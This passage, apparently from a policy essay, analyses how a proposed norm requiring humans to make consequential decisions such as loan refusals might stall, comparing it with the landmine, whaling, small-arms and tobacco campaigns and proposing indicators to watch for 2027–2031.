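A norm that spreads slowly has not necessarily stalled. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point. An observer should choose a period in advance, perhaps five years, and check whether the number of binding requirements grew during it. The length is arbitrary, but setting it beforehand keeps either side from picking the dates that suit it. Showing that resistance caused a stall takes more evidence, because a norm can also fail when few people want it.

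Counting adopters can mislead too. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of countries adopt them. The 1982 ban on commercial whaling never had that many supporters, because the commission that passed it was small. Yet *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) reports that every former whaling state except Norway had approved the ban by the end of the decade, and that all of them had stopped commercial whaling. For automated decisions, too, the number of countries that adopt a rule matters less than whether it binds the places where companies automate most.

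### Four routes to a stall

Suppose ten governments are considering a rule that a person must make loan decisions. The first will adopt it without waiting for the others. The second will adopt it once one government has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for the other nine. If nobody interferes, all ten adopt the rule. If opponents persuade only the third government to refuse, adoption stops at two, because the fourth is waiting for three examples and the rest are waiting for more. Persuading one government has then kept the rule out of eight jurisdictions.

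Real governments are less predictable, and one refusal matters less if several of them need only one example. But the model shows why resistance can be most effective early. Opponents can interrupt the sequence in four ways:

- *Blocking* stops the third government from adopting anything, for instance through a veto, so the fourth has nothing to imitate. It also denies supporters a precedent.
- *Delay* postpones the third government's decision. The rule starts to spread again when that government acts, unless the others have become harder to convince in the meantime, perhaps because their banks no longer employ loan officers.
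- *Narrowing* lets the third government adopt a rule that covers very little, such as only those refusals that no employee has signed. If the remaining governments copy it, eight of the ten will have a law that changes almost nothing.
- *Replacement* offers governments something weaker, such as a voluntary code under which banks promise to oversee their software. Ministers can then tell campaigners that they have acted, which reduces the pressure to legislate.

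A count of laws reflects blocking and delay, but it can rise when opponents narrow laws instead. CCIA used California's definition in its request to Colorado, which shows how a narrow rule can become the model for the next one.

### How opposition can strengthen a norm

Resistance can also help a norm by forcing its supporters to explain what it requires. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over a norm's *application* to a situation from disputes over its *validity*, meaning whether anyone should accept it at all. In their view, disputes over application usually strengthen a norm, while constant disputes over validity weaken it because people eventually stop treating violations as violations.

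One of their examples comes from 2008, when Myanmar's military rulers refused foreign help after a cyclone. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, invoked the responsibility to protect. Other governments rejected his interpretation, and their answers clarified the doctrine by making plain that it does not generally cover natural disasters.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how a norm applies when it is abstract and when it requires people to act rather than refrain from acting. The human-authority norm is abstract because it does not specify which decisions are serious, and it requires action because a bank has to assign someone to decide. Long arguments about the word "automated" are therefore likely even if the norm is healthy.

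Some of those arguments made the norm clearer. California's privacy agency revised its rule to set conditions for reviewers, though the revision also reduced the number of decisions the rule covered.

An argument about how a norm applies can also leave it covering almost nothing, as CalChamber's test of whether a person could overturn a decision would have done. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction therefore works better when we ask how much the norm would still cover if the argument succeeded, regardless of what its sponsor says about the norm.

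In their later work, *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) conclude that a norm remains robust under disputes over its application only if those disputes do not become permanent. In their contemporary cases, challengers turned to attacking a norm's validity because they saw international institutions' procedures as unfair. In their historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. If the finding about fairness holds for domestic agencies, a regulator that gives companies a fair hearing may protect its rule even when it rejects their requests. CalChamber's complaint about unelected board members writing policy is the sort of grievance that could turn a dispute over definitions into a dispute over the norm's validity.

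Opponents can also publicise what they resist. Newsom's veto of SB 7 kept the issue in the news, and the bill's author learned from it which clauses to remove. The bill's successor became law within a year.

### Landmines

The campaign against landmines shows that a norm can spread without the most powerful countries. By May 1997, about 60 governments, nearly a third of all countries, supported a ban on antipersonnel mines. More than 120 signed a treaty banning them that December. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but they could not veto the treaty because its supporters had negotiated it outside the forum that required consensus.

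The treaty influenced some of them anyway. A 2015 note in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* observed that these countries had changed their behaviour and largely conformed to the norm, especially by not selling mines. An actor can therefore resist a norm in law but mostly follow it in practice. A bank, for example, might oppose a bill on human review but keep its loan officers because customers expect them.

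The norm has weakened since then. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

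Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, and it has since produced and used mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful. The United States reversed its limits on mines in 2025. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes a monitoring report that found American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty covers only antipersonnel mines, so that use would not by itself have breached the norm.

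Most members have stayed in the treaty, which had 166 members in December 2025 and 162 a year later, after five countries left and Lebanon joined. At least 22 members voiced deep concern about the withdrawals, and several formally objected to Ukraine's suspension, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025). By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's standard, the norm is damaged but survives, because governments continue to treat breaches as violations.

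The Ukrainian legislator Roman Kostenko defended leaving the treaty with an argument similar to the competitiveness argument: "We cannot remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none" (quoted in Defense News' *Kyiv plans exit from anti-landmine treaty as mines litter Ukraine* (2025)). The argument is stronger in war than in lending because a state can require every bank serving its residents to follow the same rule, but no treaty can bind a country that refuses to join.

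Mines are also easier to regulate than decisions. Inspectors can count the mines in a warehouse, but they cannot tell from a signature whether a loan officer thought about Maria's application. The treaty mainly bars armies from using a weapon, although it also obliges members to clear mined land, but a human-decision requirement makes a company pay for people's time for as long as the company makes decisions. Few companies depended on selling mines, while almost any large employer might save money by automating.

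### Commercial whaling

The whaling ban shows how opponents can keep resisting after a norm appears to be established. Supporters of the ban needed a three-quarters majority in the International Whaling Commission, so they recruited new member countries. This helped raise membership from 17 in 1979 to 39 by 1982, when the commission set commercial quotas to zero. American pressure then helped enforce the decision. Sakaguchi (2013), in *The roles of activist NGOs in the development and transformation of IWC*, reports that six countries gave up whaling under the threat of US sanctions.

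The remaining opponents used the commission's own rules to resist the ban. Norway formally objected, stopped commercial whaling for several years and resumed in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with its own objection and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its programme was not reasonable for its stated research aims. It also recruited friendly countries to the International Whaling Commission, but Bloomfield estimates that its side needed about 45 more members to lift the ban. *When Shaming Fails*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how Japan eventually left the commission and returned to commercial whaling despite a long international campaign to shame it.

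Like Japan's exemption, an exemption for human involvement lets an actor continue the same conduct under a different description. The 2014 ruling shows that a court can examine whether the description is true if someone brings a case.

Scholars disagree about how badly the norm against whaling failed. Bailey (2008) argues that it failed because it was ambiguous, conflicted with other norms and never gained the support of a community of experts. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann agree that its validity had weakened, but they found no surge in whaling. Norway and Iceland together caught 516 minke whales in 2012, and people in the whaling countries were eating less whale meat.

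The norm against whaling weakened partly because governments had defended the ban as a temporary measure while scientists were uncertain how many whales were left. Once scientists found that some species were not endangered, whaling countries could accept the original reasoning and still ask for the ban to end. Supporters of human decision-making risk the same outcome if they defend limits on AI in this way.

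Campaigners who say that a person must decide because software makes too many mistakes are in a similar position. If the software improves, a bank can accept their argument and use it to ask for the rule's repeal. Better software would not remove the basis for a rule that also rests on Maria's right to contest a decision, or on the need for someone to answer for it.

The campaigners' methods also provoked resistance. Sanctions and confrontations at sea made whaling a matter of principle in countries where it no longer had much economic importance. According to *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), the dispute became a battle over values in which commission members paid little attention to scientific advice. More accurate measurements of AI's performance might likewise fail to settle a dispute about who should decide.

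Whaling differs from AI mainly in its economics. Manufacturers had been replacing whale oil since the 1820s, when textile makers began to use rapeseed oil, so the ban restricted an industry whose products people needed less and less, while automation is becoming more useful. One commission also regulated whaling, and only a handful of countries practised it, whereas no single body regulates automated decisions.

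### Small arms and tobacco

Opponents of international gun control organised across borders as effectively as its supporters. Clifford Bob found that the American gun lobby worked with civil society groups in developing countries. According to the summary in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, the two sides responded directly to each other's tactics. When campaigners presented gun control as an extension of an accepted principle, their opponents denied the connection or attacked the principle.

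In 2001 governments agreed on a non-binding United Nations programme against the illegal trade in small arms. The programme left out civilian ownership after the United States objected. The binding Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 covers transfers of weapons between countries. Neither agreement sets rules on who may own a gun. Opponents used both replacement and narrowing to keep the norm from covering the issue they cared about most.

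The gun lobby, however, could mobilise millions of owners who feared losing something they already had. Companies that resist requirements for a human to make the decision have no comparable following, because few people would campaign to let software fire them.

Tobacco companies had plenty of money but failed to stop a treaty. Internal documents that American lawsuits made public in the 1990s showed that the companies had spent decades encouraging doubt about the dangers of smoking. In 2001, while governments were negotiating, three of the largest companies introduced voluntary marketing standards. The World Health Organization's members still adopted a binding treaty in 2003, and more than 180 parties have joined it. The treaty also requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's interests.

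The tobacco industry had already won a long delay by the time its attempt at replacement failed. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, but governments did not adopt the tobacco control treaty until 2003. The United States signed it but has never ratified it.

AI is a harder case for campaigners than tobacco. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, and the medical evidence against them kept growing. Evidence on human review is mixed, and some people would receive worse decisions if a human made them. Governments also regard AI, unlike cigarettes, as a source of national power. A health ministry can keep tobacco companies at a distance, but a regulator of automated decisions needs to learn how the software works from the companies that build and use it.

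### Can lost human capacity be rebuilt?

In these earlier disputes, delay did much harm but left the remedy available, since a country can stop using mines at any time. A requirement that humans make certain decisions may be different, because it depends on people who know how to make them.

If Maria's bank dismisses its forty loan officers while legislators are still debating, it will later have to rebuild a department it could have kept, so delay makes the same rule more expensive to follow.

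Medicine provides some evidence that skills can fade even when the staff remain. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors notice things in an image, a different skill from judging whether to lend.

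The counter-argument is that organisations can rebuild lost expertise. Suppose the bank keeps five experienced officers, and each officer can train two newcomers in eighteen months. It will have fifteen officers after eighteen months and forty-five after three years, if the new officers train others at the same rate. If it keeps none, it has to hire from other banks, which works only if some of them kept their officers. A legislator who expects a long debate could therefore ask banks to retain a small group of officers in the meantime, which would cost much less than full human review.

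Countries have recovered capacities they had given up. Norway resumed commercial whaling. Finland gave notice in July 2025 that it was leaving the landmine treaty, and it plans to begin making a million mines in 2028. These governments wanted the capacity back, whereas a bank that rebuilds a department only because the law requires it may do so slowly and badly.

The danger also varies by field. Physicians who review insurance refusals can keep their clinical judgement by treating patients, but loan officers have few other places to practise theirs. Once a bank has redesigned its records for software, its loan officers may also be unable to find the information they need in a form they can read.

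Delay can sometimes help the norm's supporters. A few well-publicised failures might persuade legislators who had seen no need for a rule, and better software might prepare Maria's file so clearly that an officer could review it properly in half the time. On present evidence, the loss of capacity grows with delay, but nobody has shown that it is irreversible.

### Public opinion and AI accidents

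Public opinion could limit how long opponents can resist limits on AI. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) cites a 2025 survey in which 72 per cent of American adults said they had concerns about AI. The commentary argues that new technologies, from cars to the internet, have repeatedly caused problems that led the public to demand regulation. It adds that opinion on technology is less divided by party than opinion on many other subjects.

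People can worry about AI without wanting humans to make the decisions. The commentary lists concerns about privacy, cybersecurity, transparency and bias. A government could respond to all of them with audits and disclosure and still let software refuse Maria's loan.

The Pew Research Center got a clearer result by asking a more direct question. In its December 2022 survey of American adults, 71 per cent opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7 per cent favoured it. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old then, so opinions may have changed since. People may also reject automation in principle but accept it when it is convenient, as the job-seekers who chose an AI interviewer did.

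Bloomfield expected crises to create opportunities for both sides, but no AI accident in 2026 clearly led to a human-decision rule. The main American laws of that year, in California and Colorado, grew out of earlier proposals. California's SB 947 won eight more Assembly votes than its predecessor, but it was also a much narrower bill, which is enough to explain the difference.

Accidents may help the human-authority norm less than they help other AI rules. If an AI system damages a computer network, the obvious response is to demand better testing and security, which are limits on development. An accident supports the human-authority norm only if people believe a human would have decided differently. The lawsuits over the insurance algorithm nH Predict met this condition.

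### What would count as evidence?

Finnemore and Sikkink's work suggests two signs of a cascade that counting laws would not reveal: adoption without much pressure from campaigners at home, and departures that people feel obliged to explain. The table applies these signs and the definition of stalling to 2027–2031.

| What to observe | Evidence of stalling | Evidence against stalling |
|---|---|---|
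| New laws | Legislators keep proposing human-decision requirements, but hardly any new jurisdiction adopts one | Many adopt one, including some without a strong campaign |
| Definitions | New laws exempt any decision that a person could overturn | New laws require reviewers to have enough time, information and power |
| Start dates | Governments postpone the European and American rules again or repeal them | The rules take effect on schedule |
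| Reviewers' work | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including errors planted to test them | Reviewers catch most planted errors |
| Company explanations | Companies let software decide alone and see no need to justify it | Companies explain why no human decided, or advertise that one did |
| Human capacity | Companies dismiss experienced staff and train no successors | Companies keep enough staff to review decisions and train others |
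| Voluntary codes | Governments cite a code as their reason not to legislate | Governments turn the code into binding law |

Some observations would fit either conclusion. If regulators bring no cases under Colorado's law, businesses may be obeying it or nobody may be checking.

Evidence that the norm has stalled would not show that resistance caused the stall. Researchers could test this by comparing states where voters hold similar opinions but companies lobby more in some than in others. If the states with little lobbying adopted no more requirements for human decision-making than the others, resistance would be a poor explanation.
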